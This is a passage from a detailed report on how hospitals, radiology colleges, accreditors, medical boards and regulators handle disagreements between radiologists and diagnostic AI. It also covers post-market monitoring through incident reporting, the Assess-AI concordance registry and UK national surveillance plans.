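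But peer learning cannot replace monitoring. Radiologists choose cases for their teaching value, so the 46% is a share of the cases they discussed, not of the department's errors. A group that avoids grading people also has no way to deal with a radiologist who repeatedly misses clots. The department needs automatic counts to find patterns, meetings to discuss cases without names, and a separate, confidential process for serious concerns about one person. If radiologists suspect that cases from the meetings are used in that process, they will probably stop submitting their own mistakes.

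### Acting on a signal

Finding a problem is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. In Carey's report, Sergey Morozov argues that a hospital needs an AI governance committee that can start new training, deal with vendors or decommission a tool. The committee should decide in advance which results would make it act, because its members will be tempted to explain away an awkward result afterwards.

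The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of software for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. If disagreement rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, the College suggests reviewing the affected cases and temporarily monitoring all detections more closely. If each audit covered 100 X-rays, the rise would be from three cases to eight and could easily be chance. With 500 in each, it would be from 15 to 40, which chance would rarely produce.

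| Signal | What to check first | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rises on one scanner | Recent updates and image settings | Change the threshold or suspend the tool on that scanner |
| Disagreement rises everywhere after an AI update | Old and new versions on the same scans | Ask the vendor for a correction or the earlier version |
| One radiologist rejects far more flags than others | Blinded re-reading, including colleagues' cases | Train the radiologist, or the colleagues |
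| Rejections fall almost to zero | Accepted flags, and test cases with wrong AI results | Train all readers, or show the output only after a first opinion |

Training should be based on the re-reading of disputed cases rather than on the chart of disagreements, because a radiologist who was right to reject false flags might otherwise learn to accept them. It should also address specific errors, such as the software's tendency to mark vessels as nodules, because general advice to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would probably just replace one kind of mistake with the other.

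Changing the threshold is a good response when the software still ranks suspicious images well but flags too many images. After the mammography upgrade, a new threshold brought the recall rate back to an acceptable level while sensitivity remained high. The committee should first check how many known cancers a new threshold would miss, preferably on images from the upgraded machines.

The vendor may be able to recalibrate, retrain or replace the model, and may know whether other hospitals have the same problem. The department should send the vendor the software version, the dates, and examples confirmed by reviewers. Retraining the software on every rejection could make it miss the same clots that radiologists miss.

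The committee should suspend a tool only where it is failing, because suspending it everywhere would also lose the problems it correctly catches. The College describes a hypothetical hospital whose triage software was not approved for children and did not prioritise a child with a brain bleed. The hospital kept using the software for adults and moved all children's head scans to the top of the worklist.

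*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similarly narrow response with a chart of AI results from a single scanner. A software update came in week 6, and in week 7 the results moved too far from their usual distribution. The team paused the triage tool in week 8, corrected a fault in how the system prepared the images, and retested the tool before switching it back on. By week 10, the results had returned to normal.

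## Which institutions set the rules

Someone has to decide which disagreements between radiologists and AI a second radiologist reviews, how soon and on whose authority. Where nobody has decided, staff improvise. In *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025), a UK radiologist recounts a case they had heard about, in which software flagged a brain haemorrhage and the radiologist who reviewed the scan found none. The treating doctor, who could also see the AI result, insisted that the radiologist call a neuroradiologist at another centre in the middle of the night to confirm that there was no haemorrhage. The doctor had in effect made a rule that a specialist must immediately check any haemorrhage flag a radiologist rejects. That may be a good rule, but it applied only because of who was on duty.

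Hospital committees, professional colleges, accreditors, medical boards and lawmakers could all write rules for disagreements between radiologists and AI. Most of what they have published on AI concerns monitoring the software, and very little covers what a radiologist should do for a patient when the radiologist and the software disagree about the scan.

### Hospital AI committees

A hospital's policy binds its own staff, so its AI committee can settle details that no outside body can, such as who answers the phone overnight. The Duke-Margolis health policy institute at Duke University (2026) argues that health systems have legal as well as ethical obligations to manage risks to patients. It wants them to define who is accountable for each AI tool's risks for as long as the tool is in use.

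Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people, half in the United States and half in the UK, between March 2024 and March 2025. Most were radiologists, medical physicists or radiation oncologists. Oversight arrangements varied widely across their 15 institutions. One US physicist's hospital was still writing its policy. Motivated staff had set up many of the committees, often as unpaid extra work, and some hospitals relied on medical students and trainee doctors for part of the work. One committee included nurses, IT staff and an ethicist, and another included patients.

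The committees also differed in power. Some turned tools down. Others mainly asked for better justification, partly because members feared that colleagues would find ways around a committee that refused too often. Colleagues might also find ways around a rule about disagreements from such a committee. Participants disagreed about who should monitor a tool once it was in use. Some named the individual department, and others a central body such as the NHS or an independent third party. One US radiologist's hospital trusted vendors to report on their own products because it lacked the resources to check.

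Almost everyone agreed, however, that the clinician who uses the AI has final responsibility for the patient. That leaves radiologists answerable for a system even if nobody tracks its performance. The published findings describe no written procedure for settling disagreements at any of the 15 institutions. Some may have had one, but all except one of the US participants worked at academic medical centres, which probably have more AI governance than most hospitals.

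The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit founded by clinicians, estimates in its slide deck *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) that 72% of health systems are using or piloting AI and that under 30% have a formal governance framework. The slides give no source for either figure.

### What the two radiology colleges ask for

The March 2026 guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists comes closest to a disagreement protocol. The college asks UK departments to track how often radiologists and AI disagree and to assess the effect on patients. Each department should name someone to run the monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. Departments choose their own audit frequency, sample size and threshold for action, in proportion to the clinical risk. If an audit finds a disputed case, an expert radiologist should ideally decide what the image shows.

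The guidance treats disagreements as data about the software and has no procedure for handling an individual disagreement when it arises. It sets no time limit, requires no second reader and does not specify what the report should contain.

The guidance's sample audit, for software that detects a collapsed lung, can also understate the software's accuracy, because it counts an AI flag as a false positive whenever the radiologist's report does not confirm it. Suppose the software flags 40 X-rays and the reports mention a collapsed lung in 30 of them. By that definition, 75% of the flags are correct. If an expert then finds a collapsed lung in four of the other ten, the true figure is 85%, and the radiologists missed those four. A department that carries out the audit's review of discrepancies will avoid this mistake, but one that skips the review for lack of time will count its radiologists'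 misses as software errors.

The American guidance is looser. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written by the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, recommends that practices set up a governance group and a way to monitor each tool. The College's council approved it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Its wording on disagreements is weaker. Practices "may" monitor how often radiologists override results, to find people who need training or tools that perform badly. They should "consider" whether radiologists report the AI output and any disagreement with it.

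The American College of Radiology advises against permanently storing AI output unless a physician has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. Taken literally, this means a hospital would not keep a flag that nobody opened, even though that is the one it would most need if the patient returned with a missed bleed. The advice presumably aims to keep unchecked results out of patients' files. Storing them in a separate quality log would do that while preserving the evidence.

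The parameter is voluntary. Its preamble calls it an educational tool that does not set a legal standard of care, but a footnote cites an Arizona judge who considered such documents useful in deciding what a doctor owes a patient.

Practices that use AI responsibly can also apply for recognition under the ARCH-AI programme. The American College of Radiology's announcement (2026) lists what the programme and the parameter have in common: a governance group, an inventory of tools, local testing, monitoring with "stop rules", and data security. The list does not include handling disagreements. The parameter also has no criteria for stopping a tool and lets the governance group retire tools "as necessary".

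### An accreditor and the medical boards

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals and has a wider reach than any radiology college. The Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with CHAI to bring AI guidance to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes. In September 2025, the two published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and training.

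The guidance sensibly advises hospitals to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork, and to agree with the vendor in advance on who does the checking. But it does not cover overrides or what to do when a clinician and the AI disagree. Its examples of reportable events are unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a drop in performance after an update, all software failures. A hospital could report a radiologist's correct override as a near miss, but a radiologist's rejection of a correct flag does not clearly fit any of these categories, even though it can do just as much harm.

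CHAI has since begun to fill the gap with its governance playbooks of May 2026, which include "Clinician override & transparency" as a topic. In its slides, CHAI also advises organisations to define "escalation and override paths". The playbooks set baseline controls, which CHAI says each organisation should interpret in its own context. The Joint Commission then launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. Any healthcare organisation may apply, including those the Joint Commission does not accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certification is voluntary, so a hospital can keep its accreditation without it.

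The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license and discipline US physicians, gives the clearest instructions to individual doctors in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Under this guidance, a physician who departs from an AI recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. A physician who follows the recommendation should also be ready to explain why. Failing to apply human judgement to AI output violates a physician's professional duties, and the physician cannot ignore a result once a tool has produced it.

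Delegates from the country's 70 state boards adopted the report, according to FSMB (2024). It is nonbinding, but JD Supra recommends taking it seriously because those boards have authority over physicians.

The report has several weaknesses as a rule for radiologists. It explicitly recommends that physicians write down their reasons when they depart from the AI's advice, but only that they be ready to explain when they follow it. A busy radiologist could avoid the extra note by agreeing with the AI. Elsewhere, the report recommends documenting how the physician used any AI result. That would remove the imbalance, but radiologists would have to write a note on every scan the software processed.

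The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) also expects a physician's reason for disagreeing with the AI to be, in general, that following it would fall below the standard of care. This suits a dispute over treatment, but a radiologist who sees a vessel where the software marks a nodule is disagreeing about a fact, and "this is a vessel" should be reason enough. State medical boards regulate physicians rather than hospitals or tools, so they cannot make a hospital put a second radiologist on call.

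### State law and the EU AI Act

Some US states have begun to legislate. Under Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. The law sets no procedure for cases where the practitioner disagrees with the AI.

The American College of Radiology has drafted a bill for states to adopt, *Model Legislative Language AI Qualified End User Working Draft*, which is stricter than the College's practice parameter. It would require organisations that use imaging AI to keep a summary of how often and in what way clinicians override it, including at least the number or percentage of overrides. A regulator could not judge from that percentage alone whether the overrides were right.

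Oklahoma House Bill 1915 would require qualified clinicians to review AI output and would let the State Department of Health enforce the rules, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB1915* (2025). The House sent the bill to the Rules Committee in February 2025, and Legilist's *HB 1915* (2025) still listed it as in committee in April 2026.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes binding duties on manufacturers and hospitals. An AI tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that helps diagnose disease, so most of the AI tools radiologists use will be high-risk.

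Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. It also requires two people to confirm a result, but only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Lawmakers therefore considered mandatory second opinions but did not extend them to medicine.

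Article 26 covers deployers, meaning organisations that use the tool, such as hospitals. They must:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need
- monitor the tool, and suspend it and alert the manufacturer and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk
- keep the tool's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months

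A hospital could argue that a radiologist working alone at night has enough "support", and a regulator might disagree. The six-month minimum is too short for many disputed findings. In the invented record of the 7 mm nodule, the first scan was on 9 March and the follow-up was on 14 September. The hospital could have deleted the log five days before the follow-up, unless another law required it to keep the data longer.

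The Act also gives manufacturers a role in setting the rules. EU device law already requires them to write instructions for use, and the independent body will check the AI requirements in the same assessment as the device requirements. Once Article 26 applies, hospitals will have to follow those instructions. If a manufacturer writes that a radiologist must review every positive result before discharge, the hospital will be legally required to arrange that review. Manufacturers may also use the instructions to shift responsibility, for example by requiring more checking than any department has the staff to do.

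The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to radiology software. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only if its design changes significantly. The 2028 date may not hold for radiology, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements.

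| Source | Binding? | Provision for disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital policy | Yes, on its own staff | Whatever the hospital decides |
| Royal College of Radiologists | No | Track rates and review disputed cases in audits |
| American College of Radiology | No | Practices may monitor overrides and should consider reporting disagreements |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | No | None |
| FSMB | No, but its member boards can discipline physicians | Physician documents the reason for departing from AI advice |
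| *Model Legislative Language AI Qualified End User Working Draft* | No, it is a draft | Organisation counts and summarises overrides |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Yes | None beyond the duty to review |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from August 2028 for most radiology AI | Overseers must be able to override the tool |

No document in the table states who should settle a disagreement about a patient or how quickly.

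### Who should set which rule

A good rule-maker understands the clinical problem, reaches the hospitals that need the rule, can enforce it, and can revise it when the evidence or the software changes, but none of the candidate institutions does well on all four.

| Rule-maker | Clinical knowledge | Reach | Power to enforce | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital committee | Knows its own patients, scanners and staff | One hospital or group | Strong over staff, if managers back it | Weeks |
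| Radiology college | Strongest on imaging | National | Weak | Months to five years |
| Accreditor | Broad rather than specialised | Most US healthcare organisations | Strong only if it makes the rule a condition of accreditation | One to two years |
| Medical board | General | Every licensed physician in the state | Strong over physicians, none over hospitals | Uncertain |
| Legislature | Weakest, so it relies on advisers | Everyone in its territory | Strongest | Years |

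The speeds are rough estimates from recent examples. The Royal College of Radiologists consulted on its guidance in August and September 2025, reviewed 129 comments and published the final version in March 2026. The American College of Radiology reviews its parameters after five years, or sooner if necessary, which is a long time for software that vendors may update several times a year. The Joint Commission held its first meeting on AI guidance in September 2024, published the guidance a year later and launched the certification in 2026. The EU will apply the AI Act to medical devices four years after adopting it.

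Rules that depend on local facts should stay with the hospital, such as the score above which a flag goes to review, who is on call, and how far disagreement must rise before the hospital suspends a tool. All of these may need to change after a single software update, and a legislature could not keep up.

Radiology colleges are best placed to decide what counts as a disagreement, which findings are urgent and who is qualified to adjudicate. Counts are meaningless without common definitions, as the three different disagreement rates for the same scans at Massachusetts General Hospital showed. If a state required every hospital to report its override percentage without defining an override, the hospital with the narrowest definition would look best.

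Laws and accreditation standards are better suited to requirements that cost money and rarely need to change. Rules requiring a written procedure, a log of when each output arrived and who opened it, and retention of that log for a set number of years would still make sense after the next software update. Medical boards could require physicians to respond to a disagreement once the system has alerted them to it, and to record an honest reason. Boards should not hold radiologists responsible for flags that the hospital's system never delivered.

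### The case for local discretion

The right rule depends on the hospital. A trauma centre with a neuroradiologist in the building can promise a specialist opinion within minutes, but a rural hospital that sends its night scans to a remote company cannot. The same software may also perform differently on different scanners. These differences are a strong reason not to set national thresholds, though they give little reason not to require each hospital to choose a threshold and write it down.

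No study has established which adjudicator is the most accurate or how quickly each type of disagreement needs an answer. A national rule could therefore force hospitals to follow an unproven practice and leave them less freedom to test alternatives. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a procedure without prescribing its content, and by allowing exceptions for approved trials. They cannot eliminate it, because even a requirement to log every output assumes that the log is worth keeping.

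Staff also tend to resist rules imposed on them. One UK radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that practitioners were biased against a stroke-detection tool because nobody had consulted them before introducing it, and that some switched it off. A disagreement protocol depends on radiologists recording their reasons honestly, and no inspector can force them to do that. Consultation is still compatible with a national minimum, because the radiologists in each hospital could help decide how to meet it.

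### The case for a national minimum

When hospitals set their own rules, a patient's protection depends on whether the hospital happens to employ an enthusiast. Volunteers and trainees move on, and their committees may then stop working. Interviewees also complained that too many bodies were issuing overlapping guidance, and one UK radiologist wanted a single NHS body to oversee safe deployment. A short list of requirements would help a small hospital more than another long document of recommendations.

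A national mandate would not by itself provide the staff to meet it. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (*JAMA*, 2026) warns that following the Joint Commission's recommendations will take substantial investment, especially in monitoring. Community health centres, which CHAI describes as having limited IT systems and stretched compliance teams, might respond by giving up AI, and patients would then lose the correct flags along with the false ones. A national minimum therefore has to be cheap to meet, or come with funding or a shared service.

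Hospitals also have a conflict of interest. A committee that approved an expensive tool to save time may be reluctant to find that radiologists need more time to check it. The American College of Radiology tries to limit this by asking for impartial members and by excluding the clinician who proposed the tool from the governance group. These safeguards address individuals' conflicts of interest, but the hospital still pays for every second read it requires. A minimum set by an outside body would at least prevent the hospital from eliminating second reads entirely.

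The best argument for a national rule may be that it would give hospitals more bargaining power with vendors. A hospital cannot log when a radiologist opened an AI output if the vendor's software does not record it. Participants in the interviews described manufacturers who were reluctant even to offer trial periods, and a small health centre has little leverage over a contract. If every hospital in a country had to keep the same log, vendors who wanted to sell there would have to supply it. If hospitals set their own rules, the only good alternative is for large hospital groups to negotiate on behalf of smaller ones, which is sometimes possible.

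On balance, the arguments favour a national minimum that requires only a procedure, common definitions and a log. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends a similar division of responsibility within a health system, which it calls "central coordination with local accountability". The case for national rules on who adjudicates, or what score triggers adjudication, is much weaker until someone has compared the options.

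### An unopened flag for a brain haemorrhage

A rule could require a radiologist to review any AI flag for a brain haemorrhage within a fixed time, even if nobody has opened it. Delay is dangerous because the patient may be about to receive a clot-dissolving drug. The time limits in this example are invented, since no study has tested them.

| Level | What it could decide |
|---|---|
| National law or accreditation standard | Every hospital that uses AI for emergencies must have a time limit, a named role that responds, and a log of when each flag arrived and who opened it |
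| Radiology college | The limit for a suspected brain haemorrhage should be no longer than 30 minutes, and the reviewer must be qualified to report head CTs |
| Hospital committee | The limit here is 15 minutes, the on-call radiologist responds, and a remote radiologist takes over if there is no answer |
| Medical board | A radiologist who receives the alert must look at the scan and record a conclusion |
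| Manufacturer | The software must record the times and send a second alert if nobody opens the first |

Suppose the flag arrives at 02:10. Nobody has opened it by 02:25, so the system alerts the on-call radiologist, who is busy with another patient. The remote radiologist takes over at 02:30 and finds a small bleed at 02:36. The hospital has missed its own target but met the college's limit, and the log shows when each step happened. If this happens often, the committee can change the rota at its next meeting without waiting for a change to a guideline or a law.

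The time limit for reviewing an AI flag has to start when the flag arrives, not when the radiologist signs the report. Otherwise, a flagged scan could sit unread for hours without breaking the rule. If the flag arrives after a radiologist has reported the scan as normal, someone would have to look again within the same time limit.

The extra work should be modest, because the system in *Cross-Check QA* found fewer than two scans a month that a radiologist had reported as negative without opening a positive AI output. A timed rule would also apply to flagged scans that no radiologist had read yet, but a radiologist would have to read those with or without the rule.

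Some hospitals still could not meet the college's limit at night. If the limit were law, the easiest way to comply would be to switch the software off at 8 p.m., when the fewest people are there to catch a missed bleed. Under a college standard, such a hospital could explain the gap, join a shared on-call service, or send the flag straight to the treating doctor with a warning that no radiologist has checked it.

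The hospital would also need to decide what happens if the reviewing radiologist opens the flag and rejects it, as in the night-time call to the neuroradiologist, because the time limit does not resolve that dispute. The committee could require an immediate specialist opinion only when the treating doctor plans to give a clot-dissolving drug or a blood thinner, and leave other rejected flags until morning. Both doctors would then know before the shift when to wake the specialist.

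## Which institutions check that the rules work

A hospital could have someone review every unopened brain haemorrhage flag within 15 minutes and still harm patients, because the reviewers might keep dismissing real bleeds. The log of response times would look excellent, so finding the problem requires somebody to compare the reviewers' decisions with what later happened to the patients. If the fault lies in the software, other hospitals also need to know, and they will find out only if the hospital reports it externally.

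### Where a report can go

If a radiologist rejects the software's correct mark on a 7 mm nodule and the cancer spreads, there is no faulty product to report, because the software worked correctly. The hospital may record a patient safety incident, but the manufacturer and the device regulator will probably never hear of it.

Suppose an update makes embolism software stop flagging clots in the lower lobes of the lungs. Radiologists find nine of these clots themselves, but a radiologist who trusted the software misses the tenth. Device reporting is meant to catch faults like this. The table traces the fault from the department to the institutions outside it.

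| Recipient | What it receives | Who has to send it | What it can do | Where reports go missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A complaint, ideally with examples and the version number | US hospitals, if a patient dies or suffers serious injury; elsewhere it depends on national law and the contract | Correct or withdraw the software | Radiologists who caught the clot see nothing to report |
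| Professional registry | AI results and radiology reports | Nobody, because hospitals join voluntarily | Show that a hospital's figures have changed or differ from others' | The tenth clot counts as agreement, because both sides missed it |
| Accreditor | Policies, records and some incident reports | Hospitals that want accreditation | Demand improvements or withhold accreditation | Inspectors visit rarely and see a sample |
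| Regulator | Reports of serious incidents | Manufacturers, and US hospitals if a patient dies | Investigate, restrict or recall the product | Nobody connects the injury with the software |

Most reports probably never leave the department. In the UK, staff and patients can report problems with medicines and devices through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), respondents to an official call for evidence described underreporting, inconsistent reporting and low awareness of the scheme.

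An accreditor could find some unreported errors by asking for the records of 20 disagreements as well as the written policy. It would then see whether anyone reviewed the disagreements, whether the reviews met the hospital's time limit, and whether the hospital told the manufacturer about confirmed errors.

### What manufacturers must do under EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 makes post-market surveillance the manufacturer's job. For as long as a product is in use, its manufacturer has to collect and analyse data on quality, performance and safety, following a written plan. The main reporting duties are:

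- **Serious incidents:** the manufacturer has 15 days from learning of one to tell the national authority. It has 10 days if a patient died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health, and two days if the incident poses a serious threat to public health.
- **Trends:** the manufacturer has to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk.
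- **Periodic safety reports:** most diagnostic software falls into a class that needs an updated report every year or every two years, depending on the risk.

The manufacturer must also investigate serious incidents and correct the product where necessary. If the manufacturer does not deal with an unacceptable risk, the authority can restrict the product or take it off the market.

Serious incidents include events that might have led to serious harm, so even the nine clots that radiologists caught could count. But the event must also involve a malfunction, a decline in performance, a user error caused by the product's design, or poor information from the manufacturer. As with product liability, one missed clot does not prove any of these. The hospital would have to show that misses had become more common or followed a pattern, and it can do so only if it has been counting them.

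The definition's wording about design may affect which disagreements it covers. If software sends its alerts to a small window that radiologists overlook, as in the department that missed an embolism alert for more than two weeks, a hospital could argue that the design caused the error. The definition would less easily cover a case in which a radiologist looked carefully at a clear mark and rejected it.

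Manufacturers depend on hospitals for most of this evidence. A company whose software runs in the cloud can see how often the software flags a clot, but normally cannot see the radiologist's report or the patient's later scans. The Regulation tells EU countries to encourage hospitals to report suspected serious incidents, and some countries, including Germany, require it. Yet the European Society of Radiology's consensus on surveillance found that only 29% of deployers felt familiar with the rules. The manufacturer's 15-day reporting period starts when it learns of an incident, so a hospital that does not know where to send a report can delay the process indefinitely.

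### What the FDA requires after clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most radiology AI as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. After clearance, the manufacturer must still keep a quality system that handles complaints. Federal rules on device reporting (21 CFR Part 803) also give it 30 calendar days to report that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer has five working days to report an event that requires it to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

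US hospitals have ten working days to report a device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. In the embolism example, the hospital would have to report the tenth patient's injury if it was serious and staff suspected that the software had contributed to it. Reporting the other nine misses would be optional, although together they are much better evidence of a fault than the single injury.

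A manufacturer that corrects or removes a product to reduce a health risk generally has ten working days to tell the FDA. It also needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an FDA-approved predetermined change control plan already covers it. The plan describes what the manufacturer may change and how it will test the result. This can protect patients from a badly tested update, but it does not show how radiologists respond to the new version.

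None of these general duties requires manufacturers to routinely measure whether their cleared software is still accurate in hospitals. The FDA can order studies of certain devices after they go on sale, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance encouraging manufacturers to plan how to monitor AI performance, and in September 2025 it requested public comments on how to measure that performance in real use. Neither creates a legal duty. For ordinary cleared software, the US system still relies mainly on people noticing and reporting harm.

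### How the Assess-AI registry works

A registry can reveal some problems before anyone complains. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. In June 2026, it covered 171 facilities in 26 health systems. That is a small part of American radiology, and hospitals that volunteer for monitoring are probably better than average at it.

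Participating sites send four kinds of data, which the American College of Radiology lists as details of the examination, the AI results, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. A program called ACR Connect links the hospital with the registry, which receives the data without patients' identities. The registry then processes them in three steps:

1. A language model reads the report and extracts the radiologist's answer, such as whether there was a brain bleed. The College treats this answer as a surrogate ground truth, a stand-in for the true diagnosis.
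2. The registry pairs the answer with the AI result for the same examination and marks the two as concordant or discordant.
3. It adds up the pairs and compares the site's rates with those of other sites that use AI for the same task.

For a yes-or-no finding, concordance is simple to calculate:

**concordance = (both positive + both negative) / all matched examinations**

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 head CTs. The radiologist and the AI both report a bleed on 80 and no bleed on 880. The AI alone reports a bleed on 30, and the radiologist alone reports one on 10. Concordance is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%, and discordance is 4%.

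The American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* lists 12 of the registry's tasks, including brain bleeds, collapsed lungs, misplaced tubes, breast density and bone age. Some tasks need an extra rule. Bone age, for example, is a number, so someone has to decide how many months' difference still counts as agreement, and a generous margin would make every product look better.

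The language model's mistakes can also distort the results when real disagreements are rare. If the true discordance rate is 2% and the model misreads 1% of reports at random, the measured rate will be about 3%. A hospital with clearly worded reports might appear to have better AI than one whose radiologists write ambiguously.

Sites see their results on dashboards. The American College of Radiology's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes one for the national registry, another for the facility's own concordance, and reports on the data that each facility or its parent organisation has submitted. The submission reports can help a site notice when AI results from one scanner stop arriving. The concordance rate may look normal in that case only because it no longer includes the faulty scanner.

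The registry also tracks imaging equipment, scanning protocols and software versions, so a hospital can check whether a fall in concordance followed an update. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI* page, sites can compare themselves with facilities similar in region, type, trauma level and urban or rural setting. Sites must review the images themselves to find out what went wrong in individual cases. The ICE Community, a trade site for medical imaging, describes a separate tool called ACR Forensics for this local review.

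### Why concordance cannot show who was right

The 1,000 head CTs above could come from either of two very different hospitals. Suppose patients' later scans and treatment show which of the 30 AI-only findings were real. For simplicity, suppose also that every bleed the radiologists reported was real and that the radiologists and the AI never missed the same bleed.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
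| Concordance | 96% | 96% |
| AI-only findings that were real bleeds | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Real bleeds that radiologists missed | 24 of 114 (21%) | 3 of 93 (3%) |
| AI flags that were correct | 104 of 110 (95%) | 83 of 110 (75%) |

Hospital A needs to stop its radiologists from rejecting correct flags, while Hospital B might reasonably ask for fewer false flags. The registry's figures would be the same for both, because it collects four kinds of data and none is a patient outcome. If the registry treated the radiologist's report as the truth, it would count Hospital A's 24 missed bleeds as software errors. The Royal College of Radiologists' sample audit has the same flaw.

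Comparing a hospital's concordance with that of other hospitals does not solve this, because concordance depends on how many patients have the disease. If software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and radiologists make no errors, concordance would be about 94% at a hospital where 5% of patients have a bleed and 92% at one where 20% do. Comparing trauma centres only with other trauma centres reduces this problem. The College also offers a calculator that predicts a product's errors from how common a disease is locally.

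A more serious difficulty is that radiologists may defer to the AI. The radiologist has often seen the AI output before writing the report, so the report used as a stand-in for the truth is already partly influenced by the software. If hospitals whose radiologists accept nearly every output set the national benchmark, more careful hospitals would look worse.

The problem will grow if AI drafts the report. In July 2026, the American College of Radiology announced that it was working on an automated way to assess report-drafting models in Assess-AI. A radiologist who edits a draft starts with the software's words, so any sentence left unchanged will count as agreement. Agreement between the draft and the final report will therefore measure how much the radiologist changed, which helps estimate time saved. To measure accuracy, the registry would need later diagnoses or some reports that radiologists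 wrote without seeing a draft.

Concordance is still useful. A sudden drop at one hospital after a software update is good evidence that something has changed, and a registry can check whether the same drop occurred at other hospitals.

### The UK's plans for national monitoring

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026) proposed a single national digital system for monitoring AI medical devices in the NHS. Clinicians would have a simple way to flag errors, and the system would quickly alert local departments and the rest of the country. Where necessary, it would also collect performance data directly from hospitals, so it would depend less on busy people filling in forms.

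Workload is a large part of the College's case for a shared system, because each new tool currently needs its own monitoring arrangements. In the College's 2024 census, 56% of radiology departments said AI had not affected their workload and 37% said it had increased it, so at most 7% reported a reduction. A shared system could also help small companies that struggle to pay for their own surveillance, and ease clinicians' worries about vendors "marking their own homework". The College accepts that a system on this scale would take time and need pilots at different sites with different kinds of AI.

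The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent group that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, published its blueprint on 10 September. Two NHS doctors led the commission, and more than 12,000 people contributed evidence. Its earlier call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such a call are likely to have strong views, so that figure is not an estimate of what all clinicians think.

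The Commission wants regulators to monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use instead of relying on a single approval. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed staged authorisation of new models to a learner driver's plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision until it proved safe in practice. The public would be able to search for a device's safety information, including adverse incidents.

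Several of the 44 recommendations address the gaps in reporting. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. A report of declining performance could reveal the embolism fault before the tenth patient is harmed, which is clearly better than waiting for a serious incident.

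The Commission also recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers divide responsibility for controlling risks. A hospital could use such a contract to obtain version numbers and opening times for its own log, and the manufacturer could ask for a monthly list of confirmed errors in return. The provider's obligations under the contract matter too, because fines on manufacturers would not stop a hospital's radiologists from repeatedly rejecting correct flags.

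Public incident figures will need careful presentation, because a product with 40 reports is not necessarily worse than one with four. It may have ten times as many users, or its users may be more conscientious about reporting. Publishing the number of scans alongside the number of reports would help readers account for differences in use, but not for differences in how conscientiously users report.

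The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The response makes no immediate change to the law, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The MHRA has promised draft guidance on planned software changes by December 2026 and a detailed plan with responsibilities and deadlines by spring 2027. A board of regulators, health bodies and research organisations will meet every quarter to oversee the work. Stronger surveillance after sale is one of ten priorities.

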